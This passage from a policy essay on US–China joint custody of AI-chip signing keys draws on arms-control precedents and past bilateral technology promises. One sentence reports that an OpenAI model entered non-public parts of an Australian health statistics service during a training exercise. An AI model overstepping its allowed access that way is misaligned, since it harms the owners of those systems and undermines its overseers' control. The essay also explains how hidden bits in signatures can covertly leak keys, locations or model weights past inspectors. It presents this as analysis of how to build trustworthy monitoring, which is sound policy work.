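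Chinese officials were already concerned about American AI before the December announcement. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a disruptive advance in cyber capabilities. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Washington has reason to worry too. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research, and a Chinese discovery might stay just as secret.

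Stronger algorithms are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to adopt on a chip whose first signature check sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report an NSA warning that organisations which buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to pay for new hardware. Even where an update could change the algorithm, the old signatures would have to authorise it. A government that could already forge those signatures could authorise its own change, so the move has to come before anyone can forge them.

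The replacements may also be weaker than they look. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, but it had survived two years of expert review. Claude found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. In November, Anthropic published further work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged that this work did not threaten cryptography in use, but Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that it lowers long-term confidence in one family of lattices.

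A joint scheme could reduce its dependence on any one algorithm by requiring each government to sign every update twice, with methods based on different mathematics. A forger would then have to break both. Each government could also choose the methods for its own signature, since it would be the one harmed by a forgery. Beijing would then not have to trust an American standard to protect its veto. These measures would complicate the signature check but make secret forgery much less likely. Even so, neither government could be sure that the other had not broken every method in use.

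### Open, joint and paired designs

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to build a device that two rivals could trust. The quickest is to examine an existing design, preferably an open one. They are wary of commercial security hardware because companies build it for lower stakes and rush it to market, and buyers cannot easily judge it. Open-source projects avoid many of these problems but usually have limited resources. Examples include OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, an operating-system core. Baker and colleagues also call for thoroughly vetted open-source hardware and want leading AI chips to adopt it.

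Publishing a design lets people inspect it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they find. Dual_EC_DRBG had a public design, but it wasn't withdrawn until seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. A public design also doesn't show whether the factory built the chip to match it.

A joint design goes further, because engineers from both countries would start from scratch and justify every choice to each other. Under that rule, whoever proposed the constants P and Q would have had to show where they came from. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be especially necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, since the science of physical defences is less settled than cryptography and engineers cannot check such defences as rigorously. A joint design would probably be slow, and each side would learn how the other thinks about attacking hardware.

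If the two sides cannot work together that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs did not match. If a backdoor made the American processor approve a forbidden training run, the Chinese processor would not approve it, and the device would lock down. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. Both sides must also trust the enclosure around the component that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose several nested enclosures made by different blocs.

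Pairing would not correct a flaw in the shared specification. If both processors used the same weak signature method, both would accept the same forgery. Pairing would also make one kind of sabotage easier. A hidden function in either processor could stop the AI chip by giving a wrong answer, so the lockdown rule would in effect give each bloc a kill switch. In a verification-only scheme, the device could respond to a mismatch by marking its report as invalid and letting the chip keep running, so a saboteur could only spoil the evidence.

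## Arms control trials of monitoring equipment supplied by a rival

Nobody has tried joint or paired designs on AI chips, but engineers from rival nuclear powers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They have tried to build instruments that both sides would accept and that could operate on one country's territory, close to its military secrets. Their trials are the best practical evidence on whether rivals can share a security device, although none of the instruments could switch anything off.

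### Equipment that could lie or spy

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. The host country, which owns the container, fears that the radiation detector will also record details of the weapon's design. The inspectors fear that someone has rigged the detector to show plutonium even when the container is empty. In arms control, certification is the host's assurance that the equipment will not leak secrets or cause harm. Authentication is the inspectors' assurance that it works as agreed and gives accurate readings.

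According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), it is fairly easy to assure either the inspectors or the host alone that a detector can be trusted, because that side can build it. Taking turns to examine the same detector doesn't help much, because whoever goes last could tamper with it. The inspectors could add a transmitter, or the host could add a circuit that always gives the answer the host wants. Both sides therefore want the last private inspection, which only one can have.

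Both sides also want to keep secret how they check equipment. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers what would happen if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, supplied a detector to the United States or Russia. The host would examine it using secret methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. If the host accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had tampered with it during the examination.

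### Sensors that both superpowers could believe

Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptography at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on seismic sensors for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Each superpower would have sensors at the other's test sites. Engineers planned to protect the sensors by fitting them into a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and filling the hole with concrete, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering. Any attempt to dig out the tube would shake the sensors, which would record the disturbance.

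The data needed separate protection because they had to travel through the host's systems, and the host might replace them with readings that showed no activity on the day of a secret test. Ordinary encryption could prevent this, but then the host could not tell what the sensor was sending abroad.

Simmons's answer was a message that the host could read but not forge. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which each message holds 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. The sensor encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host has a different key that can only decrypt, so it can read the message before passing it on. The monitoring country also decrypts the message and checks for the zeros. If the host made up an encrypted message, it would have a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

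The designers assumed that both sides would cheat. A government that disliked a reading could claim that an official had defected and forged it. The designers therefore wanted the sensor to generate its own signing key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held the key. Nvidia's chips don't meet this standard, because a foreign government would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of the identity key fused into each chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their location, because anyone who stole it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

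By 1988, after nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons considered the problem of making data trustworthy solved. The scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* links the authentication systems of two or more parties, and each party has to trust only the part it supplied. An undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. But Simmons assumed that the sensor worked properly, so the scheme does not address hidden functions in the hardware.

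### A hidden message in a valid signature

Simmons also discovered that a message the host can read in full may still carry a secret. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles. Anderson describes trucks moving 100 missiles around 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to hit all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a one-bit message indicating whether the silo held a missile, and an American facility would forward it to Moscow. The Soviet Union could then count the missiles without learning where they were.

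Ten hidden bits in each signature would have defeated the plan, because ten bits can represent 1,024 different numbers, enough to give every silo its own. Locating all 100 missiles would take 1,000 bits, less than a single text message can hold.

Hiding the bits is possible because many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. In DSA, a method that became an American standard, one part of the signature is

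r = (g^k mod p) mod q,

where g, p and q are public and k is the random number. To hide a silo's number, the sensor can try one value of k after another until ten agreed bits of r match it. This takes about 1,000 tries on average. The signature is still valid, and if the sensor and Moscow also scramble the ten bits with a shared password, r looks as random as ever.

A method Simmons published in the 1980s hides far more. In the ElGamal signature scheme, the signer has a secret number u and picks a random number r for each message m. The signature is a pair of numbers, x and y, with

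x = w^r mod p and m = ux + ry mod (p − 1),

where w and p are public. The signer can use the hidden message in place of r. Anyone who knows u can then recover it by solving the second equation for r.

For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, and suppose the signer wants to hide the number 3 in a signature on the message 19. Then x = 5^3 mod 23 = 10, and the second equation gives y = 5. The intended reader solves 19 = 7 × 10 + 5r mod 22 and gets r = 3. Everyone else sees only a valid signature on 19. By 1998, Simmons thought the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

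The history is less certain than the mathematics. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), Simmons wrote the story down about 20 years later and could no longer follow some of the original notes. A reader of the blog also doubted the details about the missile and the treaty. The National Security Agency reportedly thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, and Simmons said this was because of its cost, not this flaw.

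### Why attestation has the same weakness

An American-designed chip in a Chinese data centre would be in much the same position as the Soviet sensor in an American silo. It would sign reports for American inspectors, and Chinese officials could read each report in full without noticing bits hidden in the signature. Two hundred bits could give the chip's location and the kind of work it was doing, and two signatures could carry a 256-bit encryption key.

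Stealing a model this way would take much longer. If 100,000 chips each hid 200 bits in each report, they would leak 20 million bits per round of reports, and a one-terabyte model would take 400,000 rounds. That would take 100,000 years if the chips reported quarterly, but less than five days if they reported every second. Limiting how often chips report would therefore protect a model's weights, but not keys or locations.

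Anderson's remedy is a signature method with no random number, such as RSA. Basic RSA allows only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room for hidden bits. RSA with random padding would bring the problem back, as would the main post-quantum signature standard, which allows many valid signatures for the same message. A scheme that switched to that standard to prevent forgery could therefore make spying easier.

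Another remedy is for the host to help choose the random number and then check that the signer used it. *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, describes a protocol for this. The protocol prevents the signer from hiding a message in r, but whoever contributes last has the advantage, as with the physical equipment. The host can choose its contribution so that the signature carries a message from the host instead. Simmons called this the "Cuckoo's Channel".

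### Measuring plutonium behind a barrier

The most ambitious attempt to build shared equipment was the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent monitoring without revealing how the weapons worked.

Their experts settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed mass. To answer them, a machine has to measure the radiation in detail, and those measurements are secret. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes an "information barrier" that would keep the measurements inside the machine. Shielded cabinets would block stray signals,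 and operators would have only a few simple switches. The computers would have no hard drives, and their software would be in read-only memory. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the data.

The machine would also have an open mode, in which inspectors could see the full readings from unclassified plutonium. The measuring computer would receive no signal showing which mode was on, so a rigged program could not give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. The design limits what monitoring reveals, which eases the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and exposing secrets.

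American experts demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, in June 1999. They demonstrated another the following summer, outside the Initiative but with many of the same Russian and American specialists involved. The barrier made both prototypes hard to repair. Some faults appeared only in secure mode, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because they could see no diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes.

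Russian scientists at Sarov later built a version called the AVNG, which showed its results with red and green lights. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes its three-day demonstration in June 2009. The machine was in a secure area that the American observers could not enter, so they followed the measurements by telephone from a conference room each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon.

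To make sure the video was genuine, the Americans gave the Russians objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave. They chose which plutonium sample came next, and once asked for a test with an empty container. *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG* explains that some test samples were above the thresholds of 2 kg and 0.1 and some were below, so a machine that always showed green would have failed.

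The video matched the Americans' requests, and Mayhew reports that the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials. Thron and colleagues concluded that such measures increase confidence but do not make it absolute. The observers had helped to specify the machine and saw it measure known samples correctly, which is weaker evidence than taking it apart.

Joint design was slow. Technical work began in December 1997, eleven and a half years before the demonstration, although budgets and politics caused some of the delay. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design equipment together but that it takes a great deal of work. The narrow scope of the problem helped, as did monthly calls and, in the early years, meetings twice a year. Luke still thought the project took much too long and suffered from staff turnover. Nvidia now releases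 a new leading AI chip roughly every year, so a joint design that took as long as the AVNG would be many generations out of date.

The AVNG never entered routine use. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, blames politics and quotes the project's final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent such monitoring by the IAEA. In 2002, with new administrations in both countries, the two governments declared the work a success and stopped. Mayhew agrees that political support ran out, but adds that the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment. They had agreed only that all three should design, build and test it together. So the trials showed that the measurement could work behind a barrier, but the parties had settled only on paper whose equipment to trust.

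### Exercises between friendly countries

In 2009, Britain and Norway practised inspections with their real roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear power, and Britain sent inspectors to watch it dismantle a mock weapon. UK government (2012) slides show that in a 2010 exercise, the inspectors asked for detailed information and access, while the host wanted to reveal little. The host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but agreed to let the inspectors choose items at random and carry out confirmatory checks.

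*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2015) reported that the United Kingdom and Norway were also still developing an information barrier. By then they had run six student exercises, with participants from universities in Russia, the United States and four other countries. None of this equipment has entered routine use under a treaty.

An exercise between the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 went less smoothly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes confusion and friction between the teams. The monitoring side had not expected to have to justify some of its authentication tests. Inspectors have good reason to resist doing so, because explaining a test can reveal what kind of tampering they know how to find. American and Chinese engineers checking each other's firmware should expect more trouble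 than close allies had in a role-playing exercise.

### Letting the inspectors choose the equipment

Random selection is the most useful answer to the problem of which side gets the last private inspection of the equipment. In the procedure MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two sides design the device together, and the host then examines several identical copies in private. The inspectors choose one copy for the measurement and one or more to take home and dismantle. Any spares stay under joint seal. The inspectors never get private access to the copy in use, so they cannot add a transmitter. The host cannot safely rig the copies, because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will dismantle.

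Suppose the host prepares ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle two. If dismantling always exposes a rigged copy, the odds are as follows.

| Rigged copies out of 10 | Chance that the host uses a rigged copy and escapes detection | Chance that the inspectors find a rigged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 53% |
| 5 | 14% | 78% |
| 8 | 2% | 98% |

The host's best strategy is to rig three copies, which succeeds less than one time in five. If the inspectors dismantled five copies instead of two, the host's best chance would fall to 10%. To lower it further, the inspectors would need more copies to choose from.

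Random selection works well when one instrument can check a whole store of plutonium. In a data centre, however, every AI chip is in use, so choosing one good chip does not protect against the others. The chip-sampling schemes in laboratory studies therefore depend heavily on how many chips an attacker has to alter. Random selection suits a small number of separate monitors much better, for example at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world.

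Even for simple devices, MacArthur and colleagues admit that the operational details "are not well understood". They warn that each side has to keep watch over the right copies at every stage, which can become cumbersome and expensive. They assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed.

### Detectors that did enter routine use

Inspections now routinely use equipment from outside the host country where it threatens fewer secrets. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), all but ten states are committed by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the states under these treaties declare their nuclear material for checking. In most IAEA inspections, the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host can then certify it. This arrangement is easier at a civilian power station than at a weapons store.

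New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, used simple radiation measurements. Inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. An honest host had little to hide, because such an object should have given off no more neutrons than its surroundings. The host could also examine the inspectors' equipment when it entered the country. These inspections ran from 2011 until the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and never resumed.

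The nearest equivalent for AI would be checking that chips a government had declared idle were drawing no power, which would reveal almost nothing about that government's models. Checking what a working chip is doing is closer to measuring a warhead, and that kind of monitoring stalled at the prototype stage.

### How much carries over to AI chips

Recent AI proposals borrow heavily from this work. Baker and colleagues proposed separate monitors in 2025, and Cankaya and colleagues designed some in 2026. These monitors would be outside the AI chip, where the two sides could keep them simple. Baker and colleagues would use small, jointly secured computing clusters to analyse the results. They consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem for security features built into the chip itself. Researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices, and no American and Chinese teams are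 known to have tried one together.

The arms control instruments were also much easier to trust than a chip that accepts new firmware. The specification for the Trilateral Initiative's machine kept its software in permanent memory, so an inspection today would still be valid next year. If a device accepts updates, the last party to alter it is whoever wrote the latest one. If firmware expired every three months, the two governments would have to repeat certification and authentication four times a year. An official summary of the UK government's research programme says that approved equipment should be restricted to agreed tasks. Firmware that can gain new functions through updates does not meet that standard unless both sides check every update.

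A verification-only key with fixed or rarely updated software is the closest match to what these teams built, but the match is loose. The Trilateral machine checked three things about a lump of metal, whereas a chip would have to report on constantly changing work. The system would also have to work on hundreds of thousands of chips, rather than on one carefully watched machine as in Sarov.

The trials offer almost no support for enforcement-capable keys. If the AVNG had broken down, or its makers had sabotaged it, the inspection would have stopped and the plutonium would have stayed where it was. The host had to worry about spying, but not about losing the use of the plutonium. The nearest precedent for a control device is the code lock that the United States added after the Cuban missile crisis to nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries, but those weapons were American, the hosts were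 allies, and Washington alone controlled the codes.

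## What earlier US–China promises on technology achieved

The United States and China have little experience of sharing security equipment, but they have made each other several promises about how they will use technology. The most informative is a 2015 promise not to steal business secrets by hacking, because a security company counted intrusions before and after it. The promises about AI are newer and vaguer, and so far there is much less to measure.

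### The 2015 promise and the threat behind it

In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant traced the theft of data from at least 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking metal, solar and nuclear companies. Beijing denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity. In April 2015, President Obama authorised sanctions on foreigners who took part in such theft or profited from it, and by the end of August officials were telling reporters they might soon use them against Chinese companies.

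About a week before President Xi arrived in Washington that September, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. On 25 September, the two leaders announced what Obama called a "common understanding" at a news conference (Obama administration, 2015).

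The United States and China agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015). They also promised to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, and to hold a high-level dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and how well they had responded. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rennack and Theohary) also lists a promise to promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace.

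The September agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of about 22 million people, a theft that the agreement would not have prohibited. American officials suspected China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, remarked that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

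The agreement also had no means of verification. Suppose an American company found that someone in China had stolen its jet engine design. To show a breach, Washington would have had to identify the thief and establish that the Chinese government had ordered or knowingly supported the theft. It would also have had to show that the purpose was to help a Chinese manufacturer rather than the air force, though the same file could help both. Obama seemed aware of the problem. NDTV reported that he asked whether actions would follow the words and made clear that he was still prepared to use sanctions.

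### What investigators found afterwards

The first reports were discouraging. In October 2015, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the agreement. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the two countries announced the agreement. Because CrowdStrike had blocked the attempts, it had to infer the hackers' purpose from their choice of targets.

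The best-known count of these intrusions is FireEye's June 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*. It covered 262 intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Of these, 182 hit networks in the United States and the rest hit 25 other countries. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

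American intelligence agencies broadly agreed that Chinese activity had declined. Their public threat assessments in 2017 and early 2018 both described it as well below its level before the 2015 commitments. The 2018 assessment added that most of the detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms. Such firms have obvious value for ordinary espionage, which means many of these operations may not have violated the agreement.

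Other evidence pointed to continued theft. In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with stealing from several companies, including Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. According to the indictment, the theft from Trimble took place between December 2015 and March 2016, only months after the agreement, and included hundreds of files that would have helped a competitor. Private researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. But prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment, so the case did not show that Beijing had broken its promise.

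In a March 2018 report, the US trade representative concluded that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain commercial secrets. An update that November found that the practice had continued. The report was also the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, which gave the office a reason to present the strongest case it could.

In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10 and alleged they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, the group had stolen from more than 45 technology companies since 2006. It also alleged that, from about 2014, the group had broken into managed service providers, which run computer networks for other firms, and used them to reach clients in at least 12 countries. American officials said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment,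 and Britain said China had broken a similar promise to the UK. Neither man has been tried.

The APT10 case shows a weakness in FireEye's count. A group that once broke into 45 companies separately could instead break into one provider that served all 45, and the count would fall from 45 to one even if the group stole just as much. The count also left out any intrusions that neither FireEye nor its partners detected.

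### Restraint, stealth or military reform

China may have shown real restraint, at least for a time, but the timing fits a response to American pressure better than a response to the agreement alone. FireEye dated the decline in hacking to mid-2014, soon after the charges against the five officers and more than a year before Xi's visit. It described the agreement as one point in a longer change, which it attributed partly to public exposure of Chinese hacking and to US government action.

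Another possibility is that the hacking moved to people who were harder to catch. The army unit that Mandiant exposed had been large and fairly careless. The later indictments mostly involve the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, which had a reputation for greater skill. *Hacking for Cash* (2018), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Germany and Australia, using more targeted attacks and better methods.

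Xi's military reforms may also have reduced hacking for reasons unrelated to Washington. A campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients. At the end of 2015, the army began moving its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, under tighter central control. FireEye saw intrusions fall in other countries as well as the United States, which a general reorganisation explains better than a bilateral promise does.

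These explanations are compatible, and the published data don't show how much each contributed. The agreement probably reinforced a decline already under way and helped keep down the number of easily detected intrusions for perhaps two years. It is much less clear that the agreement reduced the amount stolen. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, after its behaviour had worsened over the previous year.

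The incentives had also changed by then. In 2015, Beijing could avoid a specific set of sanctions by promising to stop commercial hacking. By late 2018, Washington had imposed tariffs over a long list of complaints, and ending the hacking alone would not have removed them. This may have contributed to the agreement's failure, although the APT10 campaign had begun much earlier.

### China's denials and accusations

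China has never accepted the American account. Loop Nauru, a Pacific news site, reported at the time of the 2015 summit that China publicly denied responsibility for the theft. After the APT10 indictment, China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and accused the United States of hacking foreign governments, companies and individuals on a large scale.

Evidence supports part of that accusation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. Chinese authorities have since accused the agency of attacking a university with links to the military, and in 2025 they accused it of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

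Obama answered in 2015 that the US government does not conduct economic espionage "for commercial gain". Washington accepts spying on a company for national security but objects when a government passes the results to that company's competitors. A Chinese official could fairly reply that this distinction suits a country whose companies already lead in many technologies. Beijing accepted the distinction on paper that year, and the G20 group of large economies adopted similar language two months later. But Huawei's engineers would see much the same intrusion whatever the NSA did with the results.

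### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two countries had never said this together before. The promise required almost nothing new of the United States, which had adopted such a policy in 2022. It probably required little of China either, since it is hard to see why Xi would want to give a machine the authority to start a nuclear war.

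Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they have kept this promise. Violations are harder to detect than commercial hacking, where victims sometimes find traces of a theft. To check, an inspector would have to examine the computers and procedures each country would use to order a nuclear strike. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that neither side would tolerate such an inspection, because it would also show a rival how to disable those systems.

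The promise may still be useful. Officials in both countries can cite it if a commander proposes automating a launch decision, and it could make later talks easier. But neither government seems to have wanted to do what the promise ruled out, so the fact that it has held is very weak evidence of how either would treat a promise that required giving up something it wanted.

### The AI agreements of 2026

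Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed the subject again at three summits in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, NOTUS reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to set up a protocol on AI safety, including who could use the technology.

The more concrete proposal came in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan just before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks did not cover export controls on chips.

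After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

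The governments have yet to explain publicly how the incident channel will work. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

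These gaps matter because AI incidents are easy to misread. EconoTimes also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese government system, Washington would have to decide whether to report an accident that Beijing might not have noticed. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. A channel would help only if one side used it promptly and the other answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries already had a secure line.

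The new dialogue has met once if the September trade talks count. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during those talks, which explains why both governments called the November session the "next" one. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue. Neither has since published a testing standard, a definition of an incident or anything else from it.

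Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first version, but probably not the other two.

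Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's published account of the meeting, reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military AI. Bessent could still be right, since leaders often agree on things their governments do not publish. But without a shared text, each government can later decide for itself what it promised.

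### How far apart the two leaders are

Xi has consistently been more open to joint rules than Trump. In Washington, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already said that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

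Joint custody of signing keys could be limited to the two countries, so Trump could in principle reject worldwide rules and still accept it. But Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology, and opponents could easily describe an arrangement that let Beijing veto changes to American chips that way.

Xi's statements are also weaker evidence of support than they appear. Beijing gives up little by calling for coordination, and doing so lets it present China as the more responsible power. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi has not said whether he would accept foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, let alone an American signature on Chinese firmware.

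Much of the progress also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

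### What these promises can test

All these promises concern conduct, and in each case the other side would struggle to prove a breach.

| Promise | What would break it | How the other side might find out |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking (2015) | Theft that a government ordered or knowingly supported in order to help companies | Trace the intrusion, then infer who ordered it and why |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | A system that could decide on a nuclear strike without a human | Spy on nuclear command systems |
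| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Unclear, because neither government has said what it must report | Learn of the incident from another source |
| Humans in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Depends on which of Bessent's versions applies | Examine weapons software, or reconstruct an attack afterwards |

With a jointly held key, Washington would know the same day if Beijing refused to sign a renewal, so the 2015 record has little bearing on open refusals. It is more relevant to secret violations, such as bypassing the device or training a model on undeclared chips, because the victim would again have to find the violation and work out who was responsible. Signed reports from chips could make that easier than tracing a hacker, provided both sides trusted the chips.

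The promises were also easy to abandon. When China suspended the cybersecurity working group in 2014, it lost only a series of meetings. The twice-yearly dialogue created in 2015 met three times before Trump first took office. A broader forum replaced it in 2017, but lapsed after a first meeting at which the two governments reaffirmed their commitments. With an enforcement-capable key, a government that withdrew could stop chips from working in both countries. That more serious consequence might make an agreement last longer, but it would also make each government more reluctant to sign.

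Compliance with easy promises is a poor guide to compliance with hard ones. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The 2024 nuclear statement fits this description well. The 2015 agreement required more, at least of China, and the United States says China broke it.

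A more hopeful lesson from 2015 is that Beijing made a specific concession when Washington had a specific penalty ready and was willing to hold it back. A future agreement on keys could use a similar bargain, perhaps with access to chips as the reward. But none of these promises gave either government control over the other's equipment. When Bessent proposed the incident channel in September 2026, the talks left out export controls, the two countries' main dispute over chips.

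## How China has treated technology that foreigners control

Chinese regulators have spent more than a decade deciding which foreign-controlled technology to let in, and on what terms. Their decisions are good evidence of what they fear when a foreigner has control, but only indirect evidence of how Beijing would treat control that it shared. Nobody is known to have offered Beijing a share in the keys to an American chip.

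### What "secure and controllable" requires

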